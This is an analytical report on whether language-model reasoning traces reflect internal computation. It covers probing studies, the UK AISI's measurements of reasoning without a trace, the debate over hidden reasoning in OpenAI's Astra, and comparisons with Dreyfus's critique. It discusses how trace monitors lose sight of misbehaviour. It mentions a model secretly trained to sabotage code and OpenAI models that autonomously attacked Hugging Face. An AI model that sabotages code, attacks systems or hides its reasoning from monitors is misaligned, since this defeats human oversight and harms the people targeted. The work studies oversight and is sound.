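| ProsQA | Planning | 27% | 4–37% |

The high agreement on GPQA fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that traces track the network's progress more closely on hard questions. But Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where writing a trace raised accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). Much of that correlation comes from ProsQA, so it is unclear whether it would hold on other kinds of problems.

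The 61.9% figure is rough. The method looks only for the right answer, so if a model settles on a wrong answer and the right one never comes up, the two readings agree at every step. The threshold of 0.3 is also low. The results changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, but a network undecided between two options could give each close to 0.5.

The scores on MMLU-Pro also look suspicious. Five models scored between 13% and 25%, and the other four scored about 90%. Qwen2.5 scored 90% with 7 billion parameters, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. These gaps seem more likely to come from how the models word or format their answers than from abrupt differences in when they settle on an answer.

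Li and colleagues also sorted the disagreements into types, and 58.0% were steps where the reading from the activations had stopped changing while the trace continued. They call these steps confabulated, though they say the label describes only the timing and the steps might serve a function their method doesn't detect. When they replaced the text of these steps, accuracy hardly changed, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the models' answers mostly didn't depend on that text.

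Their other intervention is less convincing. They removed from the activations the direction that corresponds to the answer's token, and this changed whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right in up to 55% of cases on ProsQA. But they tested only 20 cases and reported the strongest of several settings. The effect was also largest in the late layers, where the network is about to turn that direction into the written answer. Removing it there would probably change the output no matter when the network had reached its answer.

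### Signals that can pass for an early answer

The activations just before a word must contain whatever the network needs to write that word. A probe for the final answer might therefore succeed only because the model is about to write that answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate in its trace, when it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer.

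For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, hardly better than guessing. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe found it 18% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results for the two probes. The second probe could detect an artificial signal for the final answer that Han and colleagues added to Qwen's activations, so it wasn't simply too weak to find anything.

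Han and colleagues then ran a test much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, with a model in thinking mode, MMLU questions and a probe that reads every token so far. The final answer was now much easier to read than the next mention. Since the model, the task and the probe had all changed, they could not tell which made the difference. Their objection therefore doesn't overturn the finding of early answers on MMLU, which forced answering also supports, but because of it, a successful probe on another task needs a control of this kind.

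The position of the probe also matters because a probe at the end of a trace may just be reading what the trace has already stated. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about models that choose an action or decline to act. In its own test, over the first three-quarters of the trace, a probe predicted the decision only about as well as the input text did. Its score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as Cox and colleagues' scores, and rose to 0.976 at the very end, so models evidently do not always commit to a decision early.

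### Methods for newer models

R1 is by far the largest model in these studies, and most of the others have fewer than 35 billion parameters. Outsiders can't record the activations of the strongest closed models, so they depend on what the developers publish. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary text, partly because earlier tools such as attribution graphs produce output that is hard to interpret. These translations are easier to read than graphs, but they are also reports that someone has to check for accuracy.

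Anthropic has also described a set of patterns inside Claude that it calls the J-space. Each pattern is linked to a word and can be active without the model writing that word. Axios reports in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) that the patterns for "bridge" and "California" were active while Claude was copying out a sentence. In a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to sabotage code, the patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of coding responses that looked normal. Such words could reveal an influence that a trace leaves out, which would help with completeness. They are much less useful for process match because a list of active words, unlike the General Problem Solver's program trace, does not show which operations were carried out or in what order.

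## What developers report about models that reason without writing it down

The simplest way to test how much the strongest closed models depend on their reasoning traces is to prevent them from writing any. If a model still solves the problem, it must have either worked out the answer in its activations or memorized it. OpenAI and a British government institute have both published results from such tests on current models, and those results changed a lot during 2026.

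### Why long calculations have to pass through the text

The best reason to expect traces to contain steps the model actually uses is the design of the transformer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and that information moves only upward through them. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the current token and at earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 80 is therefore available to layer 81 and above. It can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it down, because every run of the network begins with the text.

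Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps and each step depends on the one before, the network needs at least ten runs and must write at least nine tokens along the way. Writing rows of dots would not help with such a calculation.

Nine tokens is very little text. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each one conveys less than 18 bits of information. So the argument shows that some information must pass through the text in a long calculation, but not that the model needs most of what it writes.

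Even when a model's reasoning passes through its written trace, a reader may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues think readers usually can, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do, but they accept that a readable trace may leave out reasoning that mattered.

They distinguish between a model's need to write and its tendency to write. A model has to write out its steps to solve a hard enough problem, but on an easy one it may do so only because training made that usual. They note that standard tests of faithfulness don't separate the two. METR's experiments came close to separating them, and found that models almost never left out a calculation they needed to do in writing.

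### Networks that repeat their layers

The argument is weaker for a *looped* (or recurrent-depth) transformer, which sends its activations through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the 100-layer network goes through 50 of its layers four times in each run, a run has 250 steps instead of 100, and the 1,000-step calculation needs three written tokens instead of nine.

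A fixed number of loops still imposes a limit, though a higher one. Korbak and colleagues were more concerned that such designs could lead to models that can do all of their successive steps in their activations and might not need to put any of them into words.

### How hard a problem a model can solve without a trace

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measures reasoning without a trace by having models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. It describes the difficulty a model can manage by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need to solve the problems. Such estimates usually mark the level at which a model succeeds about half the time.

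GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better on this test than earlier models. In Astra's system card, the document OpenAI published about the model's testing, AISI's estimate was about 30 minutes (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*). On December 2, AISI gave a higher estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

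Neither figure is precise. According to the system card, AISI had little time for its September tests, and the estimate might be too high because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Even half of either estimate would be more than double the earlier maximum. Outsiders would find the figures hard to check because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning turned off.

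A problem that takes a student 40 minutes also need not take a network as many successive steps as it takes the student. A network can work on many ideas in parallel instead of one after another, as a student does, and it has seen far more solved problems than any student. The result is therefore compatible with a limit on successive steps, but it suggests that harder problems fit under that limit than people expected from earlier models.

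We also have to compare a model's score without a trace to its score with one. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with a trace and 50% without one. Leaving luck aside, it must have needed to write on at least 30% of the problems. It may still use what it writes on the others. As the score without a trace rises, we can be sure that the model needs its trace on fewer problems.

These measurements are good evidence of a trend because they cover many problems and come from models that people use, but they can't establish process match for any particular answer. If Astra writes a page of algebra for a problem that would take a student 20 minutes, it may have solved the problem through that algebra, or it may have already had the answer, as R1 often seemed to on easy questions. The AISI figure makes the second possibility more plausible than it was for earlier models, but someone would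 have to edit the trace or examine the activations behind it to find out which happened.

AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar but broader conclusion, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is an outside check on OpenAI, but only a partly independent one, because the September estimate in OpenAI's system card also came from AISI. The 30- and 40-minute figures therefore should not count as independent confirmations of each other.

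### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's system card also reported tests in which another model reads Astra's trace and tries to tell whether Astra misbehaved in the task. The score is recall, the share of actual cases of misbehavior that the other model catches. Astra's traces gave that model less information than earlier models' traces did, although recall stayed almost perfect in some tests.

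Mowshowitz thinks the main reason in ordinary conditions is that Astra writes less. That fits OpenAI's earlier finding, in *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that longer traces made models easier to monitor. But recall mostly measures how complete a trace is, and only for facts that would reveal misbehavior. A trace could contain nearly all of a long calculation but omit the one remark a monitor needs, or contain that remark and little else.

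The system card also contains some evidence that harder reasoning still appears in traces. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems to solve alongside an unrelated task, and a monitor that could read its trace and actions always noticed that it was doing mathematics. The monitor had been told to look for this, which made the test easier, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about successive steps for problems that need writing.

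Most of the public argument was about the cause of the change. Shortly before the release, The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique was recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far, as Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

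*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that traces had been one of the few ways investigators could work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

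OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. This effectively confirms that Astra uses some looping, but how much is still unclear. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised more details. A week after the first reports, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the architecture as a rumor and questioned whether looping had much to do with hidden reasoning.

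Pachocki agreed that traces could become harder to rely on, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing in his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, 2026, that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring traces is "progressively diminishing". Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, also attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, rather than to its architecture or to training that directly rewarded or penalized the trace.

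Mowshowitz doubts that this is the whole explanation. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected AISI's estimate to be 5 to 9 minutes, not 30, and he knows of nobody who predicted so large a drop in monitorability. The gap is a reason to look for another cause, but it is not strong evidence that looping is responsible. Contamination could account for part of it, and ability without a trace need not rise at the same rate as general ability. Comparing Astra with a similar model trained without loops would be much more informative than either side's extrapolation.

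### Better prediction and reasoning without a trace

OpenAI's study of November 10 looked at this question across several stages of training. Pachocki and colleagues used two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor through its trace. One was how well the model reasons without a trace, and the other was *controllability*, or how well the model follows instructions about what its trace should be like.

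The first measure improved with lower *perplexity* in the base model, which is the network before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text. If the network gave probabilities *p₁* to *p_N* to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A network that gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two tokens. On average, it did as well as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

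It makes sense that prediction and unwritten reasoning would improve together, because textbooks and papers often skip steps. A network that has to predict the number after "it follows that *x* =" cannot write out the missing algebra first, so training rewards it for doing the algebra within a single run or for recalling the result.

If this is right, a model can stop needing a trace without any change to its architecture. The number of layers limits how many successive steps a run can contain, but not how much each step achieves. Someone who knows the multiplication table can do a long multiplication in fewer steps than someone who has to add repeatedly, and a better-trained network may similarly need fewer steps. Korbak and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that fewer tasks would require a trace as models learned to do more complex reasoning in their activations.

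Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a trace in OpenAI's study, so the critics were right to treat architecture as a possible cause. This doesn't contradict what Pachocki and Korbak said in September, because they were talking specifically about Astra. How much architecture contributed to Astra's score depends on how much looping OpenAI used.

Controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning trace, could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by models. According to the system card, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz points out that a March paper from OpenAI found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, so the effect seems to depend on how developers train the model.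 If a model can change its trace when instructed, the wording of the trace is less likely to be a simple by-product of the calculation.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they get more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evidence about perplexity, and asks the other leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to performance without a trace, as OpenAI has. According to the post, improving perplexity reliably improves this performance, but a correlation between models does not quite establish that, because models with lower perplexity may also be larger or have more layers.

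OpenAI's perplexity figures may help explain why the change seemed so sudden. Pachocki published them on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for the industry. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period seems to have come from later stages of training, including those that taught models to write long traces. Since GPT-5.3, the base models have improved a great deal.

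So for about three years models got better largely by making more use of the text they wrote, and then the underlying networks began to improve quickly too. That improvement would sharply increase what a model can do without writing, even if looping contributed nothing. The curve is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text kept out of training and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact.

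### Training traces to carry more information

Developers may be able to push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar, who rewarded traces for carrying information about the model's output, measured this by *mutual information*. If *C* is the trace, *Y* is the output and *H* is uncertainty in bits, the mutual information is:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Suppose a model refuses half of its requests. Before reading the trace, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will refuse the next one. If the trace lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trace has supplied about 0.53 bits. Nobody has to label traces as good or bad for this calculation, and the training uses no monitor.

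Bakker and Anwar first tried this on three models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor. One had learned to write compressed traces, another was trained against a monitor, and the third was trained on synthetic documents. The extra training improved monitoring for all three. In models with undamaged traces, it also made the traces more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with it.

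The greater relevance is the most interesting result here because it suggests that training can increase causal use of the trace, and not only make the trace look more informative. But the reward doesn't require any reasoning. A trace consisting only of the words "I will refuse" would remove all of the reader's uncertainty about the decision without giving a reason for it. A model could also earn the reward without doing more of its work in writing, by reaching a decision in its activations and then stating it accurately in its trace.

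## Where the comparison with Dreyfus's dispute holds and where it fails

Newell, Simon and Dreyfus agreed that a protocol was a record of what someone said while solving a problem, but disagreed about what it could prove. Researchers who study language models don't yet agree about what a reasoning trace is. The comparison with 1961 looks somewhat different under each of the three current views.

### An explanation, stored state, or text for the model's own use

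Barez and colleagues treat the trace as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, and they find that it is often false. Their best argument is that people already rely on traces as explanations. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher for papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

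The problem with this view is that most lines of a trace aren't about the model. "25 + 144 = 169" is a statement about numbers, and it is true whatever the network did. If the network recalled the triangle's perimeter from memory, the mistake is the reader's, for assuming that the arithmetic also described the network's steps. Some lines do describe the model, such as one stating that Claude used a calculator, and these can be false. The rest are better read as an argument for the answer, which can be good even if the network reached the answer another way. Barez and colleagues consider a similar reply, in which a doctor uses a trace to check a diagnosis that the model copied from cases in its training data. They answer that the doctor may come to trust the trace too much, and that it could hide a bias. That is a fair warning about how people use traces, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic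 describes the network.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as stored state, meaning information that the model leaves for its next run. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word. Such a person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would leave out most of the thinking.

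They also give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The program gets 42 by reading the first five numbers (1, 1, 2, 5 and 14) and adding 1 × 14, 1 × 5, 2 × 2, 5 × 1 and 14 × 1. It needs those five numbers, but they don't show a reader that it multiplied and added, and another program could produce the same list with a different formula. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who took those numbers literally would be wrong about all of them. So a model can depend heavily on text that is a poor record of what it did.

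Levy and colleagues give part of the reply themselves. They suggest that a network trained on huge amounts of human text may tend to use words in their ordinary sense, since a private code would go against that training and take extra computation. An experiment by Lanham and colleagues provides some evidence for this. When they altered a percentage in a trace, the model continued the calculation from the altered number, as a person would. Stored state can also be informative, since someone who reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 in the ordinary way knows exactly what the program has to work with next.

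The whiteboard comparison also understates how much of its earlier computation the model can use. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that each run exactly recreates the activations from earlier runs, because they depend only on the text. A closer comparison would let the person repeat every earlier ten-second session while working on the new word. Access to these earlier activations is why rows of dots can help some models.

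Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that a model need not use the ordinary meaning of its trace, and that people should not rely on that meaning. Their best evidence comes from models that solved mazes well after training on traces from other mazes. Accuracy was high when the training traces were all correct or all from other mazes, but dipped when the researchers mixed the two. This suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the pattern meant. In a separate study, R1's long traces worked best for training other models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability.

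These results show only that the meaning of a trace need not matter. The maze models were trained from scratch on records of a search algorithm, with no ordinary language. A model trained on English can use the meaning of "the hypotenuse is 13", and the editing experiments suggest that models sometimes do. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be readable, but say that this may be accidental. Calling it accidental seems too strong where changing a number in the trace changes the answer as the arithmetic requires.

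They also argue that R1's "aha" can't mark a sudden change in the model's internal state, because no state persists between runs and each run's input is only one token longer than the last. But activations can change a great deal from one token to the next. In Boppana and colleagues' study, such remarks were less than half as common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, which suggests that they aren't only decoration.

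Stored state seems the best general description of the three, because it follows from how a model runs. It doesn't specify whether the network processes the text as a person would, so the same trace can be stored state and also a fair account of some of the steps. Newell and Simon officially held a fairly similar view of the protocol, as behavior for a theory to explain.

### Dreyfus's premises applied to traces

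Kambhampati and colleagues compare a model's after-the-fact explanations with those given by Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, and Barez and colleagues compare unfaithful traces with human rationalization. Neither group applies Dreyfus's six premises to reasoning traces, and Dreyfus never discussed such traces, so the verdicts in this table are this report's own.

| Premise | 1961 | Today | Verdict |
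|---|---|---|---|
| Similar results can come from different processes | A program and a student could solve a problem in different ways | Right answers can follow invalid traces | Carries over |
| The evidence comes from favorable cases | Logic problems and games that people can talk through | Mostly mathematics and multiple-choice questions | Carries over |
| Investigators fitted the program to the words | Newell and Simon revised their program after studying protocols | Training changes the network and its words together | Carries over in a different form |
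| Exceptions went unexplained | Five exceptions in one protocol | Many omissions and mismatches, some of them explained | Carries over in part |
| Investigators supposed unreported steps | Silent steps of the program's kind | Silent steps inferred from gaps or errors in a trace | Carries over |
| Nothing independent confirmed those steps | Only the hypothesis supported them | The text alone still can't confirm them, though experiments sometimes can | Carries over |

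Nobody in either dispute seriously contests the point about similar results.

The point about favorable cases applies to Du and colleagues, who did most of their analysis on mathematics problems. For the model in thinking mode, they also left out the 19% of responses that had more than 600 steps. The choice of problems affected the result too. With thinking mode off, almost every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while responses to easier problems contained one less often. In the summary of his 1965 paper, Dreyfus blamed the field's confidence partly on the belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. Anyone who generalizes from school mathematics to legal advice or weeks of programming makes a similar assumption.

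But today the choice of tasks doesn't always favor the trace. Newell and Simon chose tasks on which a match was most likely. Many of the hint experiments used hints so simple that the model didn't need to write about them, which made omissions more likely. We should therefore be about as careful in generalizing from the worst results as from the best.

The complaint about fitting the program to the protocol now applies partly in reverse. The investigators changed their program to match the student's fixed words, whereas developers can change a model's words, as DeepSeek did with R1. In both cases, the resemblance is weaker evidence because somebody worked to produce it.

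Exceptions matter less now than they did in 1961 because claims about reasoning traces are usually more modest. Newell and Simon wrote of a finite set of laws behind a person's free behavior, and five exceptions in one short session were awkward for such a broad claim. Few defenders of traces say that every trace matches the process, so one mismatch doesn't refute them. Some exceptions also have a reasonable explanation, of a kind Dreyfus accepted. METR's experiments suggest that models leave out what they don't need to write, which would let us predict where omissions will occur.

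Dreyfus's complaint still applies to a defender who calls every omission mere incompleteness. Zaman and Srivastava have some evidence for reading omissions as incompleteness. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness. But a defender also has to say which omissions would be failures, because otherwise no trace could be evidence against the claim that traces are faithful.

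Unreported steps cause trouble for both sides. A sympathetic reader who finds a line of algebra missing from a model's reasoning trace may suppose that the network worked it out silently. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum made a similar inference about people, arguing that someone who learned to tie shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) ridiculed this argument, comparing it to the claim that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. Likewise, a model that learned from worked solutions doesn't necessarily carry out silently the steps it leaves out of its trace.

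Critics of traces make the same kind of inference. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but later adds 13 to the other two sides. They write that the model "internally detected and corrected the mistake". It may have, but the trace is also consistent with the network recalling 13 from memory and never using the 16, in which case it made no correction. A critic who wants to show a hidden correction needs evidence beyond the trace, just as Newell and Simon needed evidence beyond the protocol.

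Barez and colleagues ask for evidence of this sort, which they call causal validation, and propose three ways to get it: editing the trace, altering the activations linked to each step, or training a second model to distinguish traces that produced the answer from plausible ones that didn't. The third method assumes what the investigators want to find out, a problem Dreyfus would have recognized. To train the second model, they would label the original trace as the one the first model used, and an altered version as one it didn't use, without knowing whether the first model used its original trace. The other two methods don't assume this. Valmeekam and colleagues make the same demand more bluntly, writing that it seems unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring until the evidence linking them to internal computation is more than "circumstantial".

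### Differences that change the argument

Newell and Simon had to infer the student's process from his words and moves, while anyone with a copy of a model can record its activations. Investigators can therefore look for steps missing from a trace and sometimes show that a particular one took place, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the step from Dallas to Texas.

However, someone can have a complete record without understanding it. Dreyfus argued that even a perfect simulation of the brain's chemistry wouldn't help psychology. He imagined a chess player who, instead of saying that he had noticed the rook, reported that his brain had reached a chemical equilibrium described by certain equations. The log of a network's activations is rather like that report, because it is complete but unlabeled.

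The trace also feeds back into the model's computation. The student's speech fed back into his work much less directly, through the board, where the experimenter wrote each new expression for him to work from. A model's trace serves as both the protocol and the board. This makes some omissions less likely, since a model can't leave out an intermediate result that it has to read later. But the same text also has to inform human readers, and Levy and colleagues point out that the text most useful for continuing a calculation may be hard for people to read, while a clear English account may leave out something the model needs. Newell and Simon had no account of when their student would ask for a line on the board. Levy and colleagues list the corresponding question for models, what determines what a model writes down, as unanswered.

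An investigator can also rerun the same model from any point in its trace, with or without changing the trace. If nothing is changed and the random numbers that select each token stay the same, the model should in principle repeat the whole trace. Fitting a theory to one session is much less of a problem here, because the investigator can produce many new sessions to test it on. By changing a number written in the trace and rerunning the model, the investigator can find out whether the answer depends on that number without any theory of how the network works. Dreyfus's charge of circularity doesn't apply to that result, although it could still apply to someone's interpretation of it.

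Training shapes what the model writes, and it does not always favor accuracy. Korbak and colleagues note that when a model without special training in reasoning is told to think step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other output. Newell and Simon's student may also have wanted to seem sensible, but he had not gone through thousands of adjustments based on how his sentences scored.

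The last difference is that Dreyfus could use a person's experience of thinking as evidence about the process, while neither side can do so with a language model. He could cite, for example, a chess player who finds that one corner of the board looks weak. In 1992 he still held that such experiences "have to be trusted" until psychology or neuroscience gives a reason to doubt them. Nobody has established whether language models have experiences, and a model that writes "it suddenly seems obvious" has learned the phrase from people. Dreyfus's objection to the 1961 evidence holds without an appeal to experience, because it concerns what Newell and Simon could infer from their data, but his alternative account of what the student was doing depended on that appeal much more.

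### Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus had already written about neural networks in 1988, when they had just come back into fashion. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes two research programs that had competed since the 1950s. Newell and Simon wanted computers to manipulate symbols that stood for things in the world, while Frank Rosenblatt wanted to simulate a network of neurons that could learn from examples. By 1970 the first program had nearly all the money and students, and the brothers thought Rosenblatt's had lost without being fairly tested.

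They liked networks because a designer didn't have to supply rules or a theory of the subject. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that computers running simulated networks "do not count as physical symbol systems". Newell and Simon used that term for machines that produce intelligent behavior by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Defenders of the symbolic approach had asked what else intelligence could be, and Dreyfus thought networks were finally an answer.

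The Dreyfus brothers doubted that anyone could say what a trained network had learned. They discussed a small network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. Some of its internal units roughly corresponded to features that people would use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no clear meaning. Even the clearer ones also responded to other things. One can always invent a name for the inputs a unit responds to, but the brothers thought such names fell well short of a theory of family relationships.

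In 1988 they argued that the features couldn't be stable, because correcting one mistake would change the network's connections and so the meaning of its units. Dreyfus withdrew this argument in a note to the 1992 edition. A network that had found the right features would have no more mistakes to correct, so the argument assumed its conclusion. He relied instead on NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce printed English. Researchers had trained it several times from different random starting points and found no consistent features of the text in its internal units. The consistent structure they did find depended on the correct pronunciation as well as the letter.

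Dreyfus also worried about generalization. He told a story in which the army trained a network to distinguish pictures of a forest with tanks from pictures without them. It did well until the researchers tested it on new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. Dreyfus gave no source for the story, but his point doesn't depend on it. A network can give all the right answers during training and still use a different rule from the one its designer intended.

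Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar case with traces, although they don't compare it with Dreyfus's. They took a model trained on complicated mazes and tested it on grids with the start and goal in open space, which a search algorithm would solve almost immediately. The model failed on them, often after writing an extremely long trace, and sometimes reached its length limit. On mazes like those in its training, trace length had seemed to reflect the difficulty of the problem, but the open grids showed that the model had not learned to match one to the other.

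Some of the brothers' doubts have proved wrong. In 1988 networks were poor at solving problems in steps, and the brothers thought that researchers who promised to fix this sounded like the optimists of the 1960s. This time the optimists were right, partly because networks learned to write down their steps. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that substantial progress toward this kind of artificial intelligence was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. He saw promise in reinforcement learning, particularly for games and path problems, where the task determines what counts as success. The same is true of mathematics problems with known answers, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero to reason.

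The evidence about what a network has learned is more mixed. Single neurons are still hard to label, as the Dreyfuses would have expected, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas and for sums ending in 5, which most people would recognize. Dreyfus's stricter test was whether networks with different starting points would arrive at the same features, and graphs of one network can't show that.

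Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, compares Dreyfus's critique with today's networks. Shakeri grants that the attention mechanism can pick out what is relevant without explicit rules, which Dreyfus had thought computers couldn't do. But drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main influences, Shakeri argues that Dreyfus's deeper objection remains, because the network calculates relevance as a kind of closeness between lists of numbers and nothing matters to it. On this view, a network can assign 60% probability to one interpretation and 40% to another, but it can't recognize that a situation calls for commitment rather than a probability. This argument would apply equally to a model whose reasoning traces were perfectly accurate, so it can't help decide whether a particular trace is accurate.

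### Whether a parallel network supports Dreyfus

The clearest case for the comparison is Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. The model computed the sum along parallel paths, then produced an explanation that described carrying the 1. Dreyfus had argued that an orderly report doesn't establish an orderly process, and this looks like an example. Lindsey and colleagues present the result as a finding about a model and don't connect it with Dreyfus.

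Networks also weaken an argument that Newell and Simon relied on for decades. In 1958 they pointed out that nobody could specify another mechanism that would solve such problems. They later wrote that the main evidence for their symbol hypothesis was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how people or machines could act intelligently. A trained network is a specific competing mechanism, and today's networks solve much harder problems than the General Problem Solver did.

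But these networks run on digital computers, which calculate every activation in discrete steps according to fixed rules. Dreyfus could reply with his example of the ion solution, which settles into equilibrium without going through the steps that a computer would need to simulate it. That reply works for the ion solution because it exists apart from the simulation, whereas a language model is the digital calculation itself. He would have to rely on his narrower claim that the steps don't manipulate symbols for things in the world. This is plausible for a single multiplication inside the network, but less so for the trace, where the model writes "13" for the length of a side and reads it back later. In that respect, a model that reasons in writing is closer to Newell and Simon's picture than the networks of 1992 were.

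Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 also doesn't support Dreyfus's own account of thinking. In 1972 he endorsed the Gestalt psychologists' view that thinking involves global processes, which we can't understand as a sequence "or even a parallel set of discrete operations", but the graph shows a parallel set of fairly discrete operations.

The most important objection is that findings about models don't establish how people think. People who learned to carry at school may do so when they add on paper, even if a model that imitates their explanation doesn't. We can't learn from Haiku's activations whether Newell and Simon's student compared expressions and reduced the differences between them.

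An investigator who treats the student's orderly remarks as evidence of program-like steps has to assume that the student would have been less likely to make them if he had been thinking in some other way. Haiku produced an orderly account of steps it apparently didn't take, probably because it had learned how people explain such problems. This suggests that such an account is possible without the steps. A student also learns how people explain problems, so his remarks are somewhat weaker evidence than they would be if only a step-by-step thinker could have made them.
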